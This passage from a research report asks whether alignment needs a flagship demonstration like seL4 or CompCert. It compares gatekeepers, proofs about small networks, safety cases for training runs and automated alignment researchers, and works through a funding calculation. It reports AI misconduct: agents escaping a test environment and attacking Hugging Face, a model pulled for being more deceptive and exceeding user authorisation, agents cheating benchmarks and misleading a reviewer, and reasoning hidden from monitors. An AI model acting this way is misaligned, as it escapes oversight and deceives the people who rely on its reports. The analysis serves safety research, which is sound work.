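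This was a translation, so the agents had Leroy's definitions, theorems and proofs to follow. Wang and colleagues then tried something closer to new work, giving GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make the compiled programs faster without changing the main theorem. The agent chose, wrote and proved three new optimisations with no further human help, and the test programs ran in 11.7 percent less time than with the original CompCert. The agent tuned its changes on those same programs, so other programs may gain less, and compiling took about twice as long. Morrisett had feared in 2009 that programmers could hardly change CompCert without breaking its proof, but the agent changed 2,833 lines in a day and kept the theorem. Nobody had to inspect the new optimisations to trust them, because the theorem they had to satisfy was already stated.

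### Has the scarce skill moved to specifications?

A capable model can now write many of the proofs that follow a known plan. The worst mistakes in the projects by Paraskevopoulou and by Wang and colleagues were in the statements being proved, where a proof assistant can't catch them. As proofs take less work, more of the remaining risk lies in what people choose to prove.

When a trusted specification already exists, AI agents can do much of the checking too, as they did for CompCert. Checking is harder without one. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent took 30 minutes to write an interpreter for 47 basic RISC-V instructions, with 1,859 lines of verified Coq. The interpreter passed 265 tests, but a language model had also written the tests, so the same misreading of the processor manual could be in the specification, the program and the tests. The interpreter also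 ran for 12 hours on automatically generated inputs without crashing, but that doesn't show that its answers were right.

These results are a weaker test of the work between the specification and the proof. The seL4 team spent most of its effort on invariants, which can't simply be copied from a user's requirements or the C code. He and colleagues gave their system lemmas that already contained those invariants, and Paraskevopoulou gave her system a template. GPT-6 Astra's new optimisations show that an agent can plan a proof of modest size by itself, but none of these projects produced a new system comparable to seL4, with its own specification and invariants.

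Paraskevopoulou noticed the missing generalisation because she had proved a similar theorem by hand. She argues that judging and guiding a model's proofs takes expertise that is hard to acquire without writing proofs oneself. Tuch acquired his by spending two months writing routine proofs of a kind that a student could now hand to an agent.

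## What could an end-to-end demonstration in alignment look like?

The AI agents that translated CompCert got so far because Leroy had already stated what a correct compiler does. Alignment has no comparable statement, because developers and users leave many of their intentions unspoken, disagree with each other and change their minds.

An end-to-end demonstration would have to cover the whole chain from a stated goal to the working system, with its assumptions listed. At least four lines of work might lead to one. I compare them by asking five questions, which are easy to answer for seL4:

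- Is the system fixed? The kernel changes only when an engineer edits it.
- Is the property written down? Yes, in the abstract specification.
- Who or what checks success? Isabelle does.
- What remains assumed? A short list of things, such as the hardware.
- What would a doubter have to concede if it succeeded? That people can prove a realistic kernel correct, though not that the proof is worth its price.

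### A guarantee relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate that the systems are safe, as builders of critical infrastructure already do. The method needs a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI acts on, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate, which is checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the model is right.

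Suppose an AI controls the flow into a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The tank holds 100 litres. Each minute the AI adds u litres, between 0 and 5, and users draw off d litres, between 1 and 3. If the level is x, the model gives the next level as

x′ = x + u − d

and the specification is 0 ≤ x ≤ 100 at all times. A small program called a gatekeeper stands between the AI and the valve. It lets a choice of u through only if no permitted value of d could break the specification:

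x + u − 1 ≤ 100 and x + u − 3 ≥ 0

Otherwise the gatekeeper adds 3 litres if x is below 3 and nothing if it isn't. That choice always passes both tests, so by induction a tank that starts within its limits stays within them, whatever the AI proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. CompCert's register allocator, with its proved checker, uses the same arrangement.

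The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, however. Suppose the tank is full, the AI proposes 1 litre, and the outlet is blocked, so d is 0. The gatekeeper lets the litre through and the tank overflows, although every step of the proof is valid.

Many real systems involve chance, so their specifications must limit the probability of harm. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a limit relative to the probability of harm from doing nothing. For a fixed limit, one kind of certificate is a function V that assigns a nonnegative number to every state of the model. V must be at least 1 in every harmful state, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most the starting value of V. If V starts at 0.001 and the system had a 1 percent chance of reaching harm, the expected value of V would have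 to rise to at least 0.01, which the second condition rules out. For complicated systems, nobody can write V by hand, but a neural network can learn one, and checking a proposed certificate takes far less work than finding it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to produce such a demonstration. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024. ARIA planned to combine scientific models with proofs to build a gatekeeper that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Teams would then use it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page said success depended on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". That would have been a flagship project like seL4.

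The agency has since dropped that plan. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training specialised models into verification tools. International agreement that powerful AI should work only through gatekeepers also became less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, events had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Showing that a gatekeeper works reduces the danger much less if anyone can use such a model without one.

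ARIA cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems but let the first phase finish. The team on one of those projects, on medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising applications. It is still working with companies to build and test tools. This work prepares for a demonstration, but ARIA does not present a finished controller with a certificate.

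The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Its 2026 call for proposals asked teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could today, with a separate track for teams that would attack those systems. HACMS is the stated precedent, and Kathleen Fisher, who helped run HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Success would show how far AI can speed up the verification of ordinary software, but it wouldn't show that an AI system is aligned.

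If ARIA had completed its original plan, doubters would have had to concede that people can get useful work out of an AI they don't trust, wherever they can model the consequences of its actions. This is much harder for a general assistant, because its actions are mostly sentences, and their consequences depend on what readers believe and do next. Nobody has a model of those consequences to replace x′ = x + u − d.

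### A complete explanation of a small network

Researchers can also study the AI itself. After training, a neural network's weights are a fixed list of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure those weights carry out. It is hard to know whether an explanation is right, because a plausible one may leave out much of what the network does.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations into proofs to test them. In the notation of *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a verifier program V takes the weights θ and an explanation E and computes a worst-case bound:

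accuracy of the network on the stated inputs ≥ V(θ, E)

The verifier needs a good explanation to compute a usefully high bound with much less work than running the network on every input.

Gross and colleagues tried this on a network that returns the largest of K numbers, nearly the same task as the three-line max function at the start of this report. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, but it had only one layer and lacked several of the usual components.

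A simplified version shows how an explanation shortens a proof. Suppose each input consists of K numbers from 0 to 63. If K is 4, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. If K is 20, there are about 10³⁶, which is too many to try.

The network gives each number t a score q(t) and turns the scores into weights that are proportional to e^q(t) and add up to 1. Each number t then contributes v(t, c), multiplied by its weight, to the total for every possible answer c. The answer with the highest total wins. The proposed explanation is that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it. To use this, the verifier extracts three quantities from the network:

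- g is the smallest increase in score from any number to the next one up.
- a is the smallest lead that any number gives itself over another answer.
- b is the largest lead that any number gives one answer over another.

Every input that isn't the maximum has a score at least g lower, so the total weight w on the maximum satisfies

w ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−g))

The maximum favours the right answer by at least a, and the other inputs can favour a wrong one by at most b, so the network is right on every input if w·a > (1 − w)·b.

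Suppose g = 3, a = 2 and b = 5. For K = 4, w is at least 0.87, and 1.74 is greater than 0.65, so the verifier can prove that the network is right on all 16.8 million inputs by reading 64 scores and a table of 4,096 contributions. For K = 20, w is only guaranteed to be at least 0.51, and 1.03 is less than 2.43, so the proof fails. The network may still be right every time, but the verifier has to assume that the other 19 numbers are all just below the maximum and all favor the same wrong answer as strongly as any number could.

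Trained networks make this worse because their weights never match an explanation exactly, and the remainder has no pattern that a proof could use. The verifier can either read the remainder entry by entry, which makes the proof longer, or assume the worst case, which lowers the bound. When several remainders affect one another, the worst-case assumptions compound. Gross and colleagues call these remainders "structureless errors" and identify them as a key obstacle.

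They found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it, and that the tightness of the bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. But they made little progress in shortening the part of the proof that covers each number's contribution to the answer, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. They suggested that later work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates for typical cases, which would give up the guarantee that makes the method attractive. *Evaluating Explanations* credits later work on the method to Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

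So far this is the candidate most like seL4, because it has a fixed system, an exact property and a program that checks the result. A complete proof would force a doubter to concede that people can understand some neural networks well enough to prove what they do. But the property is exact because "the largest number" has a mathematical definition, unlike "what the user intended". The doubter could also repeat what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote about algorithms, that small successes don't add up to a large one. Nobody has shown that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can be divided into parts that people can explain one at a time.

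### A safety case for one training run

In aviation and nuclear power, operators make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for making such a case when it trains its most capable models. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earns a high score is strengthened.

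The process works roughly like this:

1. Before a run, the team writes a case based on three kinds of safeguard. Alignment training should stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, containment should keep it inside its test environment, and monitoring should catch it if it misbehaves.
2. Several senior managers review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run, according to the Chinese site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.
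3. During the run, automated monitors look for misaligned actions. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert within a set time, the run pauses by itself.
4. After an incident, staff investigate using records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.

Some of the guidelines protect the evidence. For example, the automated graders that score a model's work shouldn't have access to its written reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that earns higher scores, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

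A safety case needs an argument that connects these measures to a claim about risk. Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail in 1 run in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one run in a million. But a model that has learned to hide its reasoning has already defeated the alignment training and probably weakened the monitoring, so the failures aren't independent. The true rate could be thousands of times higher, and nobody yet has a sound way to estimate it.

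By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends heavily on containment during research. For now, the argument is mainly that a possibly misaligned model can't do much damage, which is useful to establish but doesn't show that the model is aligned.

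Outsiders have tested part of the argument. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a misconfiguration gave one of them limited internet access. Singh reports for Reuters, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A manager can approve a case with a hole that nobody has noticed, whereas a proof assistant would have rejected the argument until someone repaired it.

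The reviews can also block a release. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Evidence about one model may therefore not hold for the next, even when the two are closely related. The seL4 team could keep most of its proof when it changed the kernel, but a safety case needs new evidence for each model.

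The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the guidelines work by listing specific dangers. An argument that addresses every danger on the list doesn't cover those missing from it, much as seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover leaks through timing. Such omissions are more likely to matter when an AI is better than its developers at finding weaknesses.

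OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in December that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. They also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. Reviewers of its safety case would then be approving evidence they couldn't assess.

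Success would also be hard to recognise. Dangerous runs may be rare, so one run without an incident is weak evidence. After 30 such runs, the true rate of incidents could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Aviation regulators can compare a safety case with decades of accident records, which AI companies don't have. A doubter would still have to concede that a company can explain why it thinks one run is safe clearly enough for outsiders to challenge its reasoning.

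### Automated researchers that repair models

A fourth approach is to have AI systems do the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, the AI systems tried to repair an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Most of these models had 2 to 4 billion parameters.

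For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a training method and writes a short paper describing it, before it has any results.
2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
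3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure, and disqualifies it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
5. The agent posts the result where the other four can build on it.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

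The agents maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't score well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues found that optimising a single benchmark gave results that didn't generalise.

For each of the ten failures, the best-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains carried over. Models also improved in almost every case when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the repairs were often partial. In the sycophancy tests, the full system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

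Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

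The result that goes furthest involves a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of it, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work with Anthropic, note that this covers only the ten failures they measured.

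Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it had imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and the monitors were the same kind of model as the agents they watched.

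This work isn't an end-to-end demonstration, because people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, so the agents fixed only failures that were already known and measurable. Chen and colleagues say the method is weak on new or very rare failures, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. They suggest training a model to predict new failures, and building a system that turns a few examples of a failure into a test for it. They also didn't check whether the repairs last through long further training on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable.

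*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method may not extend to the rest of alignment research. Much of that research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results people find hard to judge. Even if the automated researchers don't sabotage anything, their output could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a model. The model that deleted a requirement from Paraskevopoulou's theorem made an error of this kind, and she caught it because a later proof depended on the missing part. A flawed argument about a model's motives may have no later step that exposes it.

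If automated repair keeps working on stronger models, doubters will have to accept that AI can quickly and cheaply reduce the failures people can already measure. That would matter even if it didn't reduce unmeasured failures, because an agent costs about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

### The five questions compared

The table treats each candidate as if it had succeeded in the form its supporters propose.

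| Candidate | Is the system fixed? | Is the property written down? | Who or what checks success? | What remains assumed? | What must a doubter concede? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Yes | Yes, formally | Proof assistant | A short list: in 2009, compiler, assembly and boot code, hardware | People can prove a realistic kernel correct |
| AI behind a gatekeeper | Partly: the gatekeeper is, the AI may change | Yes, within the model | Proof or certificate checker | The model matches the world | An untrusted AI can do useful work where people can model the consequences |
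| Fully explained small network | Yes | Yes, as accuracy on a stated task | Verifier program | Inputs in use resemble the stated ones | People can understand some networks well enough to prove what they do |
| Safety case for a training run | No, training changes the model | Partly, in prose | Managers with vetoes, some outside testers | The list of dangers is complete, and the safeguards don't fail together | A company can give reasons for a run that outsiders can test |
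| Automated repair | Partly: further training may undo it | Partly, as benchmark scores | Unseen benchmark, automated audit, AI monitors | Benchmarks reflect behaviour in use, and monitors catch cheating | AI can reduce failures that people can already measure |

The fully explained network matches seL4 most closely, but its task, finding the largest number, is far from what people mean by alignment. The safety case scores lowest on the first three questions, but it is the only candidate that deals with a whole frontier model during the stage of training in which OpenAI's agents got out. Automated repair also works on frontier models, and its developers can measure success, but only on the ten kinds of behaviour they chose.

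## Should alignment research bet on one such demonstration or on many smaller results?

None of the four candidates in alignment is ready to build, so a funder who backed one would be committing years of skilled work to something that may fail. The argument for doing it anyway rests on what CompCert and seL4 did for verification. It has six premises:

1. A complete demonstration refutes the claim that the goal is impossible.
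2. Building one forces the parts to fit together, which exposes the gaps between them.
3. It leaves tools that others can reuse.
4. It trains people, who take their skills to other projects.
5. The same effort spent on many smaller results would achieve less of this.
6. Alignment is enough like verification for the same things to happen there.

If all six claims are true, alignment researchers should put a large share of their effort into one end-to-end demonstration. The history of verification bears directly on the first four. Nobody has tested the fifth in a controlled way, and most objections concern the sixth.

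### Testing the first four premises

The seL4 and CompCert proofs changed beliefs, but mainly about their own kinds of program. They refuted the 1979 claim that nobody could verify a large working system, and they helped to persuade DARPA to fund its HACMS program. Yet six years after seL4, one blogger still thought practical proofs of distributed systems were a long way off, until reading about IronFleet. Similarly, a complete explanation of a one-layer network would do little to persuade someone who doubts that people can explain a frontier model.

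The second premise has the best support. HACMS combined tools from several organisations on one quadcopter. The company Galois designed Tower, a language for describing a vehicle's tasks and the connections between them. According to Fisher and colleagues, Tower's compiler produced both the low-level code and a model of the system's architecture, which tools from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota could use to analyse the whole vehicle. If the teams had published their tools separately, nobody would have had to make them work together. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs where proved code met unproved code, and a collection of separate results leaves those places unexamined.

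The record on the third premise is mixed. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the seL4 team produced Eisbach, a language in which Isabelle users write their own automatic proof procedures, and a parser that translates C into logic. Researchers built VST-Floyd, an environment for proving C programs correct down to machine code, on top of CompCert. But *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes Pilsner, a separate compiler whose developers wanted to verify parts of programs independently, which CompCert did not allow. Z3, the automatic prover that IronFleet relied on, did not come from a flagship system, and a field can also fund the development of tools directly.

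Large projects can train people for later ones, and some of the same people have worked on several. Project Everest began at Microsoft Research in 2016 to produce verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues describe it in a retrospective, *Project Everest*. Their co-authors include Chris Hawblitzel and Bryan Parno, who had worked on IronFleet, and Tahina Ramananandro, who had worked with both Leroy and Shao. But a large project also keeps such people from doing other work, and smaller projects train people too.

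### Hoare's grand challenge

Tony Hoare tried to organise verification research around one goal, and the outcome is the nearest thing to a test of the fifth premise. *The Verifying Compiler* (2003) proposed a compiler that would check programs for correctness while translating them, using statements that programmers attach to the code. Unlike CompCert, the compiler would not have to be verified.

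Hoare called the verifying compiler a grand challenge and set 17 criteria for such projects. A grand challenge needs a measure of success that people can apply at any time, and it must break down into intermediate goals. Work on it should bring some benefit even if the whole project fails. Researchers must also understand why earlier attempts failed and be able to overcome the causes. Hoare listed the verifying compiler as "abandoned in 1970s" and gave eight reasons for trying again, including better automatic provers and a large, stable body of open-source code. He warned that opportunities for grand challenges are rare. He also wrote that individuals and small teams make nearly all breakthroughs, so most research in any field should stay outside grand challenges.

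Hoare and Misra (2005), in *Verified software*, proposed verifying a million lines of code, in programs of a thousand to a hundred thousand lines each, including a compiler and an embedded operating system. They expected this to take fifteen years and more than a thousand person-years. The scientists would then have shown "the possibility of what was previously unthinkable", and others could bring the methods into ordinary use. Nearly half the effort would go into tools and the rest into verifying the code, at nearly 2,000 lines per person-year. The seL4 team managed about 680 lines per person-year, leaving out its work on tools, so the plan depended on tools getting much better along the way.

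Fourteen years later, Woodcock reviewed the results in a talk, *Verification Challenges* (2019). The initiative had organised seven pilot projects, including a file store for NASA, a heart pacemaker and a Microsoft hypervisor. The hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, had 100,000 lines of concurrent C. Woodcock described it as a target for verification and explained the tool to be used, but reported no finished proof. Neither CompCert nor seL4 was one of the seven projects, although CompCert won one of the initiative's three milestone awards.

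Woodcock measured the challenge's impact in conferences, fellowships, citations and the £2.3 billion that Britain raised in a 2013 auction of radio spectrum, another of the pilot subjects. He gave no count of verified lines, the measure that Hoare and Misra had proposed. He also listed nine organisations using formal methods in 2002 and 51 in 2019, but he acknowledged that the first list was incomplete, and many of the 51 may have started for reasons unrelated to the challenge. Hoare and Misra's paper had ended with a call for volunteers, but one of Woodcock's lessons was that a challenge needs active champions and that "it has to be their day job".

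The most productive pilot may have been Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card. In 1996 its developers wrote 400 pages of specifications, designs and proofs by hand, because they thought computers could not yet check a proof of that size at a reasonable cost. The proof exposed a bug in one of the card's protocols, and outside evaluators found an assumption that nobody had justified. Researchers later returned to Mondex with 18 different methods and tools to see how much of the work they could automate. This approach falls between one demonstration and many unrelated results, since many small teams worked on the same problem and others could compare their methods.

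CompCert took about 3 person-years and seL4 about 25, together less than 3 percent of the thousand person-years that Hoare and Misra asked for. By Hoare's own division, both were small-team projects. A project the size of seL4 takes five people for five years, and a research field can run several of those without giving up its smaller projects. Choosing between one demonstration and many smaller results is much harder when the demonstration would take a thousand person-years.

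### The argument over interpretability

Interpretability researchers disputed a similar choice in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025), who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, announced that the team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" because its own progress and other people's had disappointed him. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters, in which large models act for long periods in complicated environments.

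The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and test each project with a proxy task, which gives researchers a clear result they can't explain away. One such task is to find a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model. They would start with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those failed. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to work at Anthropic on a Claude model that could tell when people were testing it, where a simple way of steering the model's internal signals had worked better than more complex methods. He still wanted some curiosity-driven research, with a time limit and a proxy task at the end.

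Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post that gives his own views and not his team's. He compared today's methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, which often misleads the programmer, whereas a proper debugger quickly shows which assumptions were wrong. He also wanted knowledge that outlasts current models. Someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

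Gao thought the field had made measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of connected components, that contained over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each). His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because, as Gao acknowledges, his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers had used an existing model. His next step would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He wrote that full understanding "might not even be possible", but he thought research should make big bets with big payoffs.

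One reader replied that it wasn't possible, because a capable AI reflects more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even answering one question about the AI with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If Gao meant only better evidence, the reader saw no reason to call that ambitious. The reader still wanted ambitious projects in the portfolio, because they might open up new options and were more likely to apply to very different future systems.

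Another reader defended Gao by arguing that many practical safety methods work only up to a point. These methods look for a warning sign inside the model and then train the model until the sign goes away. This also rewards the model for hiding the sign, so the methods become less useful the more people rely on them. Understanding the cause would let people fix the problem itself. The reader considered a research direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, possibly with a lot of help from AI.

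Later critics made the same point against Nanda. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work and are then judged against people who only study its behaviour, so the projects that survive are those that score best on the metric, whether or not they produce understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious work could guarantee, for example, that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, and sees no equivalent guarantee from pragmatic work.

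Nanda doesn't expect one method to provide a guarantee. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that "we need a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence. He and Gao therefore disagree mainly about how much of the portfolio should go to the most ambitious part, and about whether researchers should use a proxy task or a measure of understanding to decide which projects to continue.

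### Where alignment may differ

The sixth premise, that alignment resembles verification, faces several objections.

Software verification researchers could write down their target and use a program to check whether they had reached it. In alignment, only the proposal to fully explain a small network has anything comparable. Without such a check, people who have spent five years on one project have strong reasons to declare it a success. Smaller alignment results lack a checker too, but a mistaken one does less damage, and other researchers can contradict it. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress without a complete definition of understanding. He reports that the strictest measures of interpretability now give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. Such measures are hard to game, but funders can't yet use them to see which technique is closest to succeeding.

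Models change much faster than kernels. Andronick notes that seL4's proofs have to evolve with its code, but most of the old proof survives each change, while a new model has new weights throughout. A demonstration that takes five years would describe a model that nobody uses any more. It would still be worth having if repeating it for a second model took a small fraction of the original work, as moving CompCert to a new processor did. So supporters of a single large demonstration should be asked to show early that their method carries over to a second model.

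The flagship proofs also came after decades of smaller results, such as the compiler proofs that started in 1967, and the seL4 team ran a pilot before committing. Hoare's criteria allow for this, since they require researchers to know why earlier attempts failed. His list of past challenges included translating Russian into English, which had failed in the 1960s, and playing Go at a professional level, which he thought too difficult in 2003. Neural networks have since done both, so a goal can be achievable later even if an early attempt fails. Nanda and Gao disagree about how ready interpretability is. One reader of Gao's post wanted to start again with one-layer models and understand them completely before moving on to two layers and four.

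seL4 is also a misleading guide to the odds of success, because people remember it better than the projects that fell short. By Heiser's account, none of the three rival projects that Tuch and colleagues named in 2005 produced a verified kernel fit for general use, although one of them, Verisoft, reported a proof of about 245,000 steps, larger than seL4's at the time. Counting seL4, those three rivals, UCLA's kernel, the Provably Secure Operating System and Bevier's Kit, one project in seven produced a realistic verified kernel. These seven aren't a random sample, and several of the others left useful ideas behind, but together they are a better basis for a forecast than seL4 alone.

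A visible success on a narrow property could also give people false confidence. The seL4 Foundation still tests its verified kernel, partly because the proof assumes some of the code is correct, but a customer told only that the kernel is verified may not know about that assumption. Hoare and Misra wanted every claim of correctness to come with a plain statement of its assumptions and limits. Alignment needs this even more, because a company could cite a proof about a small network to help sell a much larger one. Small results can also mislead when people treat a good benchmark score as evidence of alignment.

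Finally, a demonstration helps most when the people who must act on it are waiting to see whether the thing can be done, and disbelief may not be what holds alignment back. In verification, the belief that large proofs were impossible probably kept money and students away from the field, and a counterexample could correct that belief. Alignment has some disbelief too, since Google DeepMind's team gave up its ambitious goal partly because its progress was disappointing. But ARIA dropped its flagship partly because it doubted that everyone would use gatekeepers, and a working gatekeeper would not have removed that doubt.

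### A budget with invented numbers

A simple calculation with made-up numbers can show how these considerations interact. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 person-years and has three options.

Betting on many smaller results could mean funding 20 projects that each take 5 person-years and have a 50% chance of success. If each success is worth 1 point, the expected total is 10 points.

**One large project.** It takes all 100 person-years. Success is worth 50 points. Failure is worth 2, for the tools and trained people it leaves behind. If the chance of success is p, the expected value is

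50p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 48p

This exceeds 10 when p is greater than 1/6, or about 17 percent.

The funder could treat the first 10 person-years of the large project as a pilot and continue only if it goes well. If it goes badly, the funder would spend the other 90 person-years on 18 small projects, with a combined expected value of 9 points. Suppose the pilot goes well 90 percent of the time when the full project would succeed, and 30 percent of the time when it would fail.

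If p = 20 percent, the project would succeed for 20 of every 100 funders in this position. After the pilot, 18 of these continue and get 50 points each, while the other 2 stop and get 9 each. The project would fail for the remaining 80. Of these, 24 continue because of a misleading pilot result and get 2 points each, while 56 stop and get 9 each. The total is 900 + 18 + 48 + 504 = 1,470 points, or 14.7 per funder. In general, the pilot plan is worth 6.9 + 39p points.

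| Chance of success | Many small projects | One large project | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **10** | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.8 | **10.8** |
| 20% | 10 | 11.6 | **14.7** |
| 40% | 10 | 21.2 | **22.5** |
| 60% | 10 | **30.8** | 30.3 |

With these numbers, small projects are best if the large project's chance of success is below about 8 percent, and committing to the large project at once is best if it is above about 54 percent. In between, starting with a pilot is best. One success in seven kernel projects would put the chance at 14 percent, which justifies a pilot but not an immediate commitment.

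The value of success matters as much as its probability. A successful demonstration might be worth only 20 points if it covered a narrow property or a model that companies soon replaced. The large project would then need a 44 percent chance of success to beat the small ones, and the pilot plan would need a 26 percent chance.

AI agents change the result only if they help one kind of project more than the other. If they halved the work for the large project alone, the funder could spend the other 50 person-years on small projects, and the threshold for the large project would fall from 17 to about 6 percent. If they halved the work for both kinds, the threshold would stay at 17 percent.

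The pilot is useful only because its result depends on whether the project would work. Suppose the pilot went well 60 percent of the time whether or not the project would work. The pilot plan would then be worth 4.8 + 28.8p, and for every value of p one of the other two options would be better. The lack of a checker in alignment matters most here, because a pilot could seem to go well even if the project would fail. The seL4 pilot could have ended without a proof, or with one that cost too much. HACMS had a similar test, since its teams had to hand the red team working vehicles every 18 months.

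An interpretable GPT-1 could serve as a pilot for Gao's programme. Its builders would have to choose a measure beforehand and say what score would make them stop.
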